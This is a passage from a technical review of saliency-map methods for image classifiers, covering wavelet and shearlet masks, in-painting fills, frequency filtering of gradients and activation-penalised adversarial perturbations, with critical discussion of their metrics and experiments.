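This argument makes the doubtful assumption that transforming the masked image again gives back exactly the masked coefficients. That is true of an orthonormal wavelet basis, which has as many coefficients as pixels, but the shearlet transform in the experiments produces 49 coefficients for each pixel and colour. Most sets of that many coefficients are not the transform of any image, so transforming the masked image again will generally give different coefficients. The conclusion may still be true, because shearlets at distant places or angles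 barely overlap, but the proof needs a further step.

A similar theorem covers WaveletX, but it requires smooth wavelets. It fails for Haar wavelets because keeping one coefficient of a gradual ramp from dark to light leaves a sharp step. Kolek and colleagues had already seen CartoonX produce pictures made of large squares when they used Haar wavelets.

Even if their proofs were complete, the theorems would not rule out every adversarial pattern. They concern continuous images and infinitely fine scales, whereas a picture 256 pixels wide can be halved only eight times. They also concern edges, and a fine ripple that rises and falls smoothly does not count as an edge. A wavelet mask cannot create a ripple from nothing, but real photographs contain faint noise at every scale, and a mask can keep some parts of that noise and remove others.

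A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of 150,528 wavelet coefficients a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. In a photograph of a plain grey wall, the camera's noise might give nearly every coefficient a value of 1/255 or −1/255 at random. About half of the coefficients then lower the score, and deleting exactly those raises it by

75,264 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 3.0

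This shifts the log-odds by about 3, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 95% in a two-class classifier. CartoonX and ShearletX use the same mask for all three colours, which in this example halves the shift to about 1.5 and lowers the final probability to 82%. The change in the picture would still be invisible, and nobody would look for it among the edges. The sparsity penalty encourages deletion anyway.

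Deletion can also change what a picture shows without adding an edge. The figure 8 on a digital clock has seven separate bars, and switching some off can produce any other digit. In the most striking examples, MobileNetV3-Small classified some hangers as a crab and a football as an iron, and the ShearletX pictures do show something like a crab and an iron. The researchers concluded that the classifier had seen these objects. But the search favours any selection of edges that keeps the score for "crab" high, whether or not the classifier relied on those edges in the full photograph. The soundness test of Gupta and colleagues, described earlier, would help check the researchers' conclusion. If ShearletX could also produce a convincing lobster from the hangers after the classifier had ruled out "lobster", the crab picture would be weak evidence that the classifier had seen a crab.

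### Scoring sharp masks

The ShearletX paper defines an explanation artefact more narrowly than this, as an artificial edge, and measures it with the hallucination score:

HS = (edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image) / (edge pixels in the image)

If a photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 600, of which 560 were already in the photograph, then 40 are new and the score is 40/2,000 = 0.02. Lower scores are better. The clock figure would score 0 after turning from an 8 into a 3, because all its remaining edges were in the original.

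A second measure, the conciseness-preciseness score, rewards explanations that keep the class probability while discarding most of the image:

CP = (share of class probability retained) / (share of image information retained)

The score divides the fraction of the probability that an explanation retains by the fraction of the information it keeps. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the explanation keeps 5% of the information, the score is 0.75/0.05 = 15. A smooth mask that retains 90% of the probability with 20% of the information scores only 4.5. Because the score is a ratio, however, it can be high for useless explanations. One that retains 10% of the probability with 0.5% of the information scores 20, although the classifier no longer recognises the object.

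The researchers measured information in three ways: the entropy of the coefficients, the sum of their absolute values, and the sum of absolute pixel values. They compared four kinds of mask on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues, set to keep 20% of the image, had hallucination scores very close to zero. ShearletX and WaveletX scored moderately higher on average, but their worst scores were far lower than those of unsmoothed pixel masks. In one picture, an unsmoothed mask produced the outline of a barn that was not there.

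ShearletX beat the smooth masks and WaveletX on all three versions of the conciseness-preciseness score. The results were similar for smooth masks that kept 5% or 10% of the image, and for MobileNetV3-Small. But the unsmoothed pixel masks scored highest on the entropy version, so artefacts can raise this score, and it should be read alongside the hallucination score. Together, the two scores show that ShearletX gives more compact explanations than smooth masks but adds a few extra edges, though they do not rule out the noise patterns in the calculation above.

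The larger number of coefficients also makes the method slow. On MobileNetV3-Small, ShearletX took 54.26 seconds per image, about five times as long as the smooth masks (11.61 seconds). WaveletX took 7.99 seconds.

### Later uses of wavelets

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies the idea to gradients. It differentiates the classifier score with respect to the wavelet coefficients, arguing that pixels show where a classifier responds but not what it responds to. For an orthonormal wavelet basis, this is the same as taking the wavelet transform of the ordinary gradient. The transform keeps all the information in the gradient and sorts it by scale, so a person can see how much relates to fine texture and how much to broad shapes.

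*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) uses wavelets for a different purpose. Its method, WaFR, deletes squares of the image by replacing them with a coarse version, made by filling each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with the cell's average colour. This removes fine detail and keeps the broad layout, although the flat cells have edges of their own. For a small image, WaFR applies 1,023 random masks and estimates how much each cell contributes to the score. It represents these contributions partly as Haar wavelet patterns, so a large coherent region needs few terms.

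For large images, WaFR first deletes each of 16 squares in turn, then divides the squares whose deletion had the largest effect into quarters and repeats the test. In artificial scenes up to 8,192 pixels wide, where the researchers knew which checkerboard the classifier had to detect, the highest point of the map fell on that checkerboard at least 99.5% of the time. On microscope slides with billions of pixels, WaFR scored 0.949 for ranking patches with tumours above normal ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next best method scored 0.922, but the difference was not statistically significant.

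WaFR does little to separate overlapping patterns, because it still deletes whole squares. Danese and colleagues also acknowledge that WaFR can miss evidence that occurs twice. If either of two tumours is enough for the classifier, deleting one barely changes the score.

### Filling the hole with a plausible picture

An in-painter is a generative model trained to complete photographs with missing parts. If it replaces a deleted bird with branches and sky, the classifier receives something close to an ordinary photograph, and there should be fewer artificial edges and colours for it to react to. Chang and colleagues built this into a mask search in 2018. They wanted to know what the classifier would answer if it had not seen a region r, which they defined as an average over plausible contents:

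p(c | x without r) = E[p(c | x without r, fill)]

Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of being kept. At each step it draws a batch of masks in which every pixel is either fully kept or fully deleted, uses an in-painter to fill in the deleted pixels, and adjusts the probabilities by following the gradient of the classifier's score. The final probabilities are the saliency map. Masks with intermediate values do not work well with an in-painter, which requires each pixel to be marked as either present or missing. When Chang and colleagues used a threshold to make such masks binary, the results depended heavily on the threshold.

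They compared six fills on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet, using the preservation game. The saliency metric in the table is from Dabkowski and Gal and crops the image to the highlighted region. Lower is better in both columns.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training data | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
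| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder, a generative model | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention, a stronger in-painter | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest in-painter had by far the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps highlight small, informative regions, sometimes outside the object, such as the net around a fish. A box around such a region will not match a box around the whole fish. The saliency metric is the better evidence because it is measured on a crop that contains no generated content.

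Even with generated fill, maps made without smoothing still had artefacts, which appeared as small specks outside the objects. Chang and colleagues kept a coarse grid of 56 by 56 values and a total-variation penalty to reduce them, but found that a strong penalty also removed real signal. They saw more artefacts in the deletion game, and suspected that this was because that game is easier to win. A deletion mask succeeds if it raises the score of any of the 999 other classes, while a preservation mask has to support one particular class.

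Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, reached the opposite conclusion about the two games. In the preservation game, the in-painter has to generate a background from the object alone, and theirs filled it with feathers and beaks. In the deletion game, it only has to extend the background over the object, which is much closer to what it was trained to do. They added this in-painter to three existing methods: a sliding grey square, the masks of Fong and Vedaldi, and LIME, which greys out random segments of the image and estimates each segment's effect.

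Their experiments show how much a simple fill can distort the classifier's answers. A grey square of 53 by 53 pixels placed entirely outside the object still changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for a square of generated fill. In photographs with segments greyed out for LIME, about 20.5% of the classifier's top answers were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. In one picture of a freight car, greying out parts of the background lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there.

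Simple fills can also leave evidence of the object they replace. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs and classified the results with the network Inception-v3. It correctly classified 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% of the photographs with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey bird and 8.9% with a generated background. Noise reduced accuracy to 4.4%, but its strange texture may have pushed the classifier towards other answers, so this result does not make noise the best fill.

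The in-painter improved the maps only slightly. Agarwal and Nguyen had to redesign Fong and Vedaldi's search before adding the in-painter, because the penalties on area and total variation left the generated content little influence. The redesign alone cut the localisation error from 29.35% to 24.4%, and the in-painter reduced it by a further 0.37 points. The in-painter also cut the error from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME and from 41.9% to 38.95% for the sliding square. Phang and colleagues had similarly found that generated fill barely improves the localisation of trained mask networks. The fill makes the classifier's outputs more sensible, but the choice of search can affect localisation more.

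### Removing and rebuilding

Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, go further by rebuilding the whole image. In their method, DoRaR, one network selects a fixed number of small chunks of the image. One generator reconstructs the image from these chunks, and a second reconstructs it from everything else. Training rewards the selecting network if the classifier gives the same answer for the first reconstruction as for the original image, but a different answer for the second.

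DoRaR's second reconstruction guards against masks that encode the answer. Some earlier methods trained a new classifier on masked images, and that classifier could learn to identify the class from the mask itself. With one such method, VIBI, a new classifier reached 72% accuracy on handwritten digits from a single pixel in an irrelevant corner, because the pixel's position encoded the digit. DoRaR makes the mask harder to recognise by filling the gaps with random values from the training data. It also checks whether the unselected part still contains the evidence, as it would if the selected pixel were only a code.

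On MNIST, with 24 of 49 chunks selected, the classifier recognised 89.1% of the digits rebuilt from the selected chunks and 13.03% of those rebuilt from the rest, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With Real-X, another trained selector, the figures were 89.0% and 72.8%. The separation was poor on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With 128 of 1,024 pixels selected, the classifier recognised 44.35% of the images from the selected pixels and 48.4% from the rest, compared with 95% of the originals.

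These tests use newly trained generators of the same type as DoRaR's own, which may favour it. Qin and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer, on recordings of mouse movements instead of images. They inserted four straight segments into half of the recordings and trained a classifier that detected them with 99.78% accuracy. Of the points that DoRaR selected, 76.51% lay in the inserted segments, compared with 32.7% for the plain gradient and none for VIBI. SmoothGrad, which uses no generator, reached 79.2%. SmoothGrad had been the worst of the seven methods on MNIST with four chunks, so a good result in the reconstruction test does not guarantee that a method finds the true cause.

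### When the in-painter restores the evidence

Kolek and colleagues avoided in-painters in CartoonX. Suppose an in-painter has learned from street scenes to draw a car whenever the image contains a traffic light, and the classifier responds only to cars. If a mask keeps the traffic light and deletes the car, the in-painter will draw a new car and the score for "car" will stay high. The explanation will then highlight the traffic light, which the classifier never used. In the deletion game, the car could seem unimportant for the same reason. The ShearletX paper repeats the objection and fills with noise instead, which is unnatural but which people can understand.

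There is evidence that in-painters restore what a mask has deleted. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and found that the class probability was higher after generated fill than after blur, noise or an average colour. They counted this as a success, because scattered gaps should not hide an object. But a mask search can also leave scattered gaps, and the fill then hides the effect of the deletion by restoring the probability.

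Agarwal and Nguyen's results partly address this concern. When they deleted an entire bird, the in-painter usually drew background, and the classifier rarely recognised the species. The in-painter is more likely to restore the object when part of it remains. In their freight-car picture, a square covered part of the car, and the in-painter completed it. A search that keeps deleting until the classifier's score collapses should remove enough of the object to prevent this, but its mask will then include parts that the classifier may not need.

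A defender of generated fill can also say that restoring the car is correct. Chang and colleagues ask what the classifier would output if it had not seen a region, and if the rest of the photograph makes a car nearly certain, the output should hardly change. This is a reasonable question, but the answer depends on the information in the photograph as well as how the classifier uses it, so it is the wrong question for someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on cars or traffic lights. Comparing several in-painters would help, since a region that matters with only one of them probably matters because of how that in-painter fills it. Filling the region with the average of nearby pixels is also a useful comparison because it cannot produce a car.

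The objection is especially strong against DoRaR, whose generators learn to produce images that the classifier will label correctly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect in-painter would add information about the class. They also report that when DoRaR could select only four chunks of a ship photograph, it selected sky and water over the ship, and they took this to mean that the background is sometimes more useful to the classifier than the object. But a generator trained on such photographs could learn to put a ship between sky and water, and the classifier might then be responding to the generated hull. Photographs of ships in dry dock would test, without any fill, whether the classifier needs the water to recognise a ship.

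## The case for filtering gradients and limiting changes in activations

Smooth masks, wavelets and generated fill all restrict how a method may edit the image. A gradient map involves no edit, so its speckle must have another source. One view is that much of it comes from how a network shrinks the image from layer to layer, and that a simple filter can remove it without changing the classifier. As a related remedy for methods that do edit the image, some researchers propose penalising edits that disturb the network's internal activations.

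### The frequency profile of a map

RISE does better than gradient methods on the usual benchmarks, even though it uses only the classifier's outputs and they have access to all of its weights. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in the fine detail of the maps.

They used the Fourier transform, which writes a map as a sum of waves. A wave with one cycle per image has one bright half and one dark half. In a map 224 pixels wide, the fastest wave has 112 cycles and switches between bright and dark at every pixel. At each frequency, they averaged the strength of the waves over all directions and over 1,000 images, then fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. A steep downward slope means the maps are smooth, and a slope near zero means they contain a lot of fine detail.

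Gradient methods produced more high-frequency content than RISE and other methods that cover parts of the image, and they also had lower benchmark scores. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients only in the last layers, was in between. The two families of methods differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that high-frequency content causes the low scores. To show that it does, Muzellec and colleagues had to find where this content comes from and remove it.

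### Where the checkerboard comes from

Most convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, often by max-pooling. A max-pooling layer divides its input into small windows, such as 2 by 2, and passes on only the largest value in each. During backpropagation, the position that held the largest value receives the whole gradient and the other three receive nothing. If the incoming gradient is 1 everywhere, each window gets one 1 and three 0s. Average pooling would give all four positions 0.25, keeping the gradient uniform.

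Convolutions that skip positions have a similar effect. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16 by 16 image and a filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at a quarter of the pixels and 1 at the rest, whatever the image shows. ResNet50 also contains filters one pixel wide with a stride of 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through such a layer.

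Muzellec and colleagues measured the slope of the gradient at every layer of ResNet50, working back from the output to the image. The slope jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks of layers and stayed fairly stable within the blocks. An untrained ResNet50 with random weights had similar jumps, so training does not cause them. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the high-frequency content, although some remained, perhaps because of strided layers. Results for VGG16 were similar. Reducing the stride of its pooling layers to 1 also reduced the fine detail, while increasing it from 2 to 4 made little difference.

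These controls are good evidence that the network's architecture causes the checkerboard, but they don't show that the gradient is wrong. If a max-pooling window holds the values 0.90 and 0.89, a tiny change to the second has no effect on the layer's output. But raising the second value by 0.02 makes it the largest, and the gradient moves to its position. The pattern within the window is correct for tiny changes but misleading for slightly larger ones, which is a reasonable argument for spreading the gradient over the window.

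*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes a way to filter the gradient inside the network, by sharing it among the positions in proportion to their activations. With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an incoming gradient of 1 becomes 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The resulting maps are smoother. Muzellec and colleagues instead leave backpropagation unchanged and filter the gradient once it reaches the image.

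### Whether the filtered gradient still describes the classifier

FORGrad takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes all frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the rest back. The filtered gradient then replaces the original in whichever method the user prefers. SmoothGrad, for example, would average filtered gradients.

Before using it in explanations, Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the filtered gradient still predicts the classifier's behaviour. For a small change ε to the image, the gradient predicts a score of about

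f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε∇f(x)

The researchers replaced ∇f(x) with filtered versions and measured how much the prediction error grew. Even after heavy filtering, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or its own values in random order gave much larger errors. On two newer networks, zeros and reordered values gave errors about ten times those of the most heavily filtered gradient. The researchers concluded that the gradient's high frequencies are noise and carry no information.

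The test shows that the low frequencies carry information, since zeros did much worse. Whether the high frequencies carry none depends on which changes one tries. The stripe detector from the eight-pixel example has a gradient that alternates between 1 and −1, which a low-pass filter reduces to zeros. Brightening all eight pixels by 0.1 doesn't change the score, as the filtered gradient predicts. Raising the odd pixels by 0.1 and lowering the even ones by 0.1 adds faint stripes and increases the score by 0.8, but the filtered gradient still predicts no change. Adversarial examples often consist of changes like these stripes. The published test varies ε but has no separate result for adversarial changes, so it can't rule out that the filter removes the patterns to which the classifier is most sensitive.

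### The cut-off and the results

Muzellec and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and explanation method. They tried values from 224, which leaves the gradient untouched, down to almost 0, which removes nearly everything. They then picked the value with the highest "faithfulness" (insertion score minus deletion score) on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. For the gradient multiplied by the image on a ResNet, the best cut-off was 10. At 80 the map still consisted of scattered patches, and at 5 it was too diffuse to be useful.

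They then tested the methods on another 1,280 photographs, using two more measures. The fidelity metric deletes random sets of pixels and calculates the correlation between the drop in the score and the total importance that the map gave to the deleted pixels:

fidelity = corr( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , f(x) − f(x without S) )

Here S is a random set of pixels and φᵢ is the map's value at pixel i. The stability metric is the distance between an image's map and the map for the same image with added noise, so lower is better.

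The table gives the results for ResNet50 before and after filtering. SquareGrad and VarGrad are variants of SmoothGrad. SquareGrad averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Fidelity | Stability (lower is better) | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 | 0.89 |
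| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 41.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 48.3 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.45 → 0.46 | 0.003 → 0.005 | 40.9 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.003 → 0.004 | 40.6 |
| Grad-CAM, unfiltered | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 5.24 |
| RISE, unfiltered | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 626 |

Filtering greatly improves the scores of plain gradients and SmoothGrad and adds almost no computing time. A filtered plain gradient takes less than a second per 100 images, while RISE takes more than ten minutes. But RISE has the highest score in the first column, Grad-CAM also beats the filtered plain gradient, and SquareGrad and VarGrad reach 0.36 without a filter. Fast gradient maps with good scores on this measure were therefore already available without FORGrad.

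Filtering the finished map instead of the gradient also helped, but less, with SmoothGrad reaching 0.32. Filtering and averaging are both linear, so their order should not matter. The difference presumably comes from another step, such as taking absolute values, or from the choice of cut-off.

Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on the same measure that they report, but overfitting is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.37, because they tuned only one number and tested it on other photographs. The more serious problem is that a frequency can count as noise under one measure and signal under another. When they plotted fidelity against the cut-off, the best value was often different from the one they had tuned.

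Fidelity barely changed, which the researchers attribute to the metric. They made random maps by placing a soft blob somewhere in an empty image, then made a second set by scattering the blob's pixels. The blobs had a fidelity of 0.14 and the scattered pixels had 0.31, not far below the 0.39 of a real gradient map. Because random dots score so high, fidelity is a poor basis for deciding whether to remove dots from a map.

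The same control showed no such bias in the difference between insertion and deletion, which was −0.018 for the blobs and 0.041 for the scattered pixels. But the blobs were placed at random, whereas a gradient map is usually brightest somewhere near the object. After smoothing, the insertion test reveals the object in large pieces instead of scattered dots. The classifier may recognise those pieces regardless of which pixels it used in the original photograph.

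The separate insertion and deletion scores are consistent with this explanation. When Muzellec and colleagues repeated the tests with noise as the fill, filtering the plain gradient raised its insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but made its deletion score slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. SmoothGrad's overall gain was only 0.03 with this fill, compared with 0.14 in the earlier tests. Their statistical analysis also found strong evidence that filtering affects insertion but only weak evidence that it affects deletion. Deleting the pixels that the filter demotes therefore disrupts the classifier about as much as deleting those it promotes, which would be expected if some of the pixels it demotes were adversarial artefacts.

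The stability results also need careful interpretation. VarGrad's stability values are about a hundred times smaller than those of most methods, and on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, its value was 0.0000000001. These values probably reflect the small numbers in VarGrad's maps more than real stability. Filtering also shrinks the numbers in a map, so it could lower the distance without making the map more stable relative to the size of its values.

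On other networks the benefit was smaller or less regular. With ConvNeXt, the plain gradient rose from −0.01 to 0.06, but Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. With a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and has no max-pooling, the plain gradient rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, although SmoothGrad rose from 0.11 to 0.17. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the absence of pooling and suggest that transformers may have a different source of noise. This explanation fits their account of the checkerboard, but it also implies that filtering helps most on an older kind of network.

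*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) also objects that the filter uses the same cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies. A cut-off that suits photographs of dogs could erase the evidence in a photograph of a spider's web.

### Later frequency analyses

FORGrad measures frequency by how quickly a map changes from one pixel to the next. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, instead studied how quickly the score changes when a single pixel gets brighter. They proved that taking a gradient exaggerates fast fluctuations.

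Suppose the score depends on the brightness x of one pixel as

f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x)

In the score sin(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x), the second term is a ripple that never moves the score by more than 0.01. But the derivative is cos(x) + 10 cos(1000x), so the ripple's largest contribution to the gradient is ten times that of the main trend. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, this multiplies the ripple's contribution by e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero, and leaves the main trend almost unchanged.

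A map made this way therefore mainly shows a band of frequencies, because the gradient weakens the slow changes and the noise removes the fast ones. For the squared version of SmoothGrad, the weight given to frequency ω with noise of standard deviation σ is proportional to

ω² e^(−8π²σ²ω²)

The saliency map is most sensitive to fluctuations at frequency ω ≈ 0.11/σ, where σ is the noise level, so doubling the noise halves this frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that two noise levels can give contradictory rankings of the same pixels for the same classifier. Choosing the level that gives the best-looking map, as Smilkov and colleagues did, amounts to choosing which of the classifier's fluctuations to show. One proposed remedy, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over a range of noise levels.

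The analysis also gives a reason to square the gradients. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the ordinary average is 0, although the pixel affects the score in every copy. The average of the squares is 1. On ImageNet, squaring improved the deletion score from 0.179 to 0.157 for SmoothGrad and from 0.182 to 0.168 for Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input. SpectralLens scored 0.169. Squaring may also explain why FORGrad did not improve SquareGrad and VarGrad. Neighbouring pixels with gradients of opposite sign can have similar squared gradients, so those maps may already be fairly smooth.

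*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies the preference for low frequencies to the path from the baseline to the image. Ordinary Integrated Gradients brightens a black image evenly, so fine detail and broad shapes appear at the same rate. Spectral Integrated Gradients instead breaks the image into components by singular value decomposition and adds the dominant ones first. Fine detail mostly appears near the end of the path, which leaves less of the path on which erratic gradients can accumulate. The example maps have less clutter in the background, but this is evidence of faithfulness only if the background did not affect the classifier's output.

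*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the analysis of noise levels, argues that a speckled gradient correctly describes a network with sharp transitions and so is not noise. Most image networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner. The paper's theorem states, under several simplifying assumptions, that the more a network's output depends on fast changes in pixel values, the more fine detail its gradient has across the image. In support, the paper reports that networks trained with a smoothed version of ReLU had smoother gradients.

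They measure fine detail by the expected frequency of a map, the average of its frequencies weighted by their power:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

S(ω) is the map's power at frequency ω, scaled to add up to one. The explanation gap is the difference in EF between a method's map and the plain gradient. In units of 0.0001, the plain gradient of a simple convolutional network had an EF of 0.390 and SmoothGrad had 0.286, a gap of 0.104. SmoothGrad's gap was only 0.017 on ResNet50 and 0.001 on a vision transformer, whose plain gradient was already smoother. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both ResNet50 (0.130) and the vision transformer (0.041).

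The gap measures how far a method departs from the plain gradient, which by definition has a gap of zero. Using the gap to judge faithfulness therefore assumes that the plain gradient is the faithful explanation, so the gap cannot be evidence for that claim. The gradient describes only tiny changes, so someone who cares about changes large enough to see would not accept this assumption.

Muzellec's group and Mehrpanah's group reach different conclusions, but both trace the fine detail to the network's architecture, and the untrained ResNet50 is compatible with either view. A max-pooling network really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, even before training. The groups disagree about whether an explanation should include sensitivity that the network would have regardless of what it learned. Training may also blur the distinction between architectural and learned sensitivity,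 because the gradients that adjust the weights contain the same checkerboard, as *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) describes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the noise encodes features that the model has learned.

### Penalising changes in activations

A filter treats all fine detail alike. A more selective approach looks inside the network for signs that a change to the image is exploiting a weakness. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) start by observing that an adversarial example already has the form of an explanation, because it is the smallest change to the image that would have produced a different answer. They wanted to know why such changes are invisible and why they aren't confined to the object.

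Small changes to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's output partly because, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, many tiny changes add up. Another reason is exploding gradients. As a change passes through the network, each layer can magnify it. If each of 16 layers magnifies a change by a factor of 1.5, the total factor is 1.5¹⁶, or about 657, so a change of 0.001 at the input becomes about 0.66. Few changes are magnified this much, but a search that follows the gradient will find them.

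Elliott and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the change in the activations. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and M(x′) the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C^(l)(x′) − C^(l)(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

The first term pushes M towards a target T below zero, where the classifier gives a different answer. Most experiments used T = −2. The last term keeps the change to the pixels small, as in an ordinary adversarial search. The middle term is new and penalises changes in C^(l), the activations of layer l, summed over a chosen set of layers. With λ′ = 10,000 and λ = 1, these changes are penalised heavily.

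Suppose one candidate changes the pixels by a total of 0.01 and the activations by 0.05, both in squared units, while another changes the pixels by 1 and the activations by 0.01. An ordinary search selects the first because its pixel change is 100 times smaller. With the penalty, the total to be minimised is about 500 for the first and 101 for the second, so the search selects the second, which changes the image more but the activations less.

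To get a saliency map, Elliott and colleagues squared the change at each pixel, averaged it over the three colour channels and usually blurred the result. The maps concentrated on objects and often highlighted the texture inside them, such as the knit of a sock, whereas SmoothGrad highlighted the outline. They connect this with earlier findings that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture.

They also ran the search without the penalty, so readers can see what the penalty contributes. The localisation results are for VGG19 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion and deletion results use 5,000 photographs, and the pointing game results use PASCAL VOC.

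| Test | Without penalty | With penalty | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error | 0.46 | 0.43 | Grad-CAM 0.48 |
| Deletion, no blur (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | RISE 0.12 |
| Insertion, no blur | 0.42 | 0.54 | RISE 0.65 |
| Insertion, slight blur | 0.54 | 0.62 | RISE 0.65 |
| Pointing game | 81.2% | 85.1% | Smooth masks of 2019: 88.0% |

The penalty improves the results in every row of the table. Multiplying the map by the gradient reduced the localisation error further, to 0.41, the lowest of the methods compared. However, Elliott and colleagues chose the layers for this test using the first 1,000 validation photographs and reported results on the first 2,000, so the two sets appear to overlap.

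Blurring the penalised map after the search had finished raised its insertion score from 0.54 to as much as 0.63 and worsened its deletion score from 0.07 to 0.12. FORGrad changed the plain gradient's scores in the same directions, but by less. Smoothing a map evidently tends to improve insertion and worsen deletion, whether or not the fine detail it removes is noise. Another baseline in the same comparison, the difference between the photograph and a blurred copy of it, highlights edges without using the classifier. It scored 0.14 for deletion and 0.59 for insertion, better than the plain gradient's 0.19 and 0.51.

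Even with the penalty, people could not see the changes to the image. Elliott and colleagues took this as a sign that both explanations of adversarial examples are partly right. With the exploding gradients blocked, the search can still add up many small changes, so the final image is still an adversarial example, but the change is now mostly on the object. The map shows where the classifier is vulnerable when changes in its activations are limited. A viewer who sees a highlighted butterfly may wrongly assume that the change affected its wing pattern in some recognisable way.

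Some maps highlighted things near the object, including children near a tricycle and people in front of a mountain. The researchers list these maps as failures, but they may be correct, since photographs of tricycles often include children and the classifier could have learned to use children as evidence of a tricycle.

### Building the mask from activations

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, had already used changes in activations to guide a mask. Feature inversion means reconstructing an image from the activations of one layer. Reconstructions from early layers keep nearly every detail, while those from late layers keep only rough shapes, so the network discards information as it goes. Du and colleagues used this to find the parts of an image that survive. With a blurred copy of the image as the fill, they look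 for a small mask that keeps the late activations of the masked image Φ close to those of the original x:

‖f^(l₀)(Φ) − f^(l₀)(x)‖² + γ‖w‖₁

In this formula, f^(l₀) stands for the activations of the last pooling layer. If they match exactly, so must everything after that layer, including the classifier's answer. A mask that got the right answer through strange activations would have a high loss.

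The vector w appears because the search does not set the mask's pixels directly. In VGG19, the last convolutional layer produces 512 coarse maps of 14 by 14 cells, each of which responds to a different kind of content, such as faces or wheels. The mask is a weighted sum of these maps:

m = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ^(l₁)(x)

Du and colleagues build the mask from a weighted sum of 512 activation maps, which they rescale to the range from 0 to 1 and enlarge smoothly to the size of the image. The optimisation adjusts only the weights, which cannot be negative, and the second term of the objective pushes most of them to zero. The mask cannot contain fine stripes because none of the activation maps do. Du and colleagues had also tried total variation and blur, but found that these only smoothed the result.

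After ten steps, the mask covers every prominent object. A second search of 70 steps then adapts it to one class:

−f_c(Φ) + λf_c(Φ_bg) + δ‖w‖₁

Φ_bg is the complementary image, which blurs what Φ keeps and keeps what Φ blurs. This combines the preservation and deletion games, as Dabkowski and Gal had done. The second search drops the term that compares activations, so only the mask's coarse ingredients and its starting point still protect it against artefacts.

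On the ImageNet validation photographs, the method's localisation error was 38.2%, five points lower than that of Fong and Vedaldi's masks and slightly higher than that of Dabkowski and Gal's trained network. In the pointing game it scored 54.7%, about the same as Grad-CAM at 55.0% and not far above the 48.3% from always pointing at the centre. It took about 8 seconds per image on VGG19.

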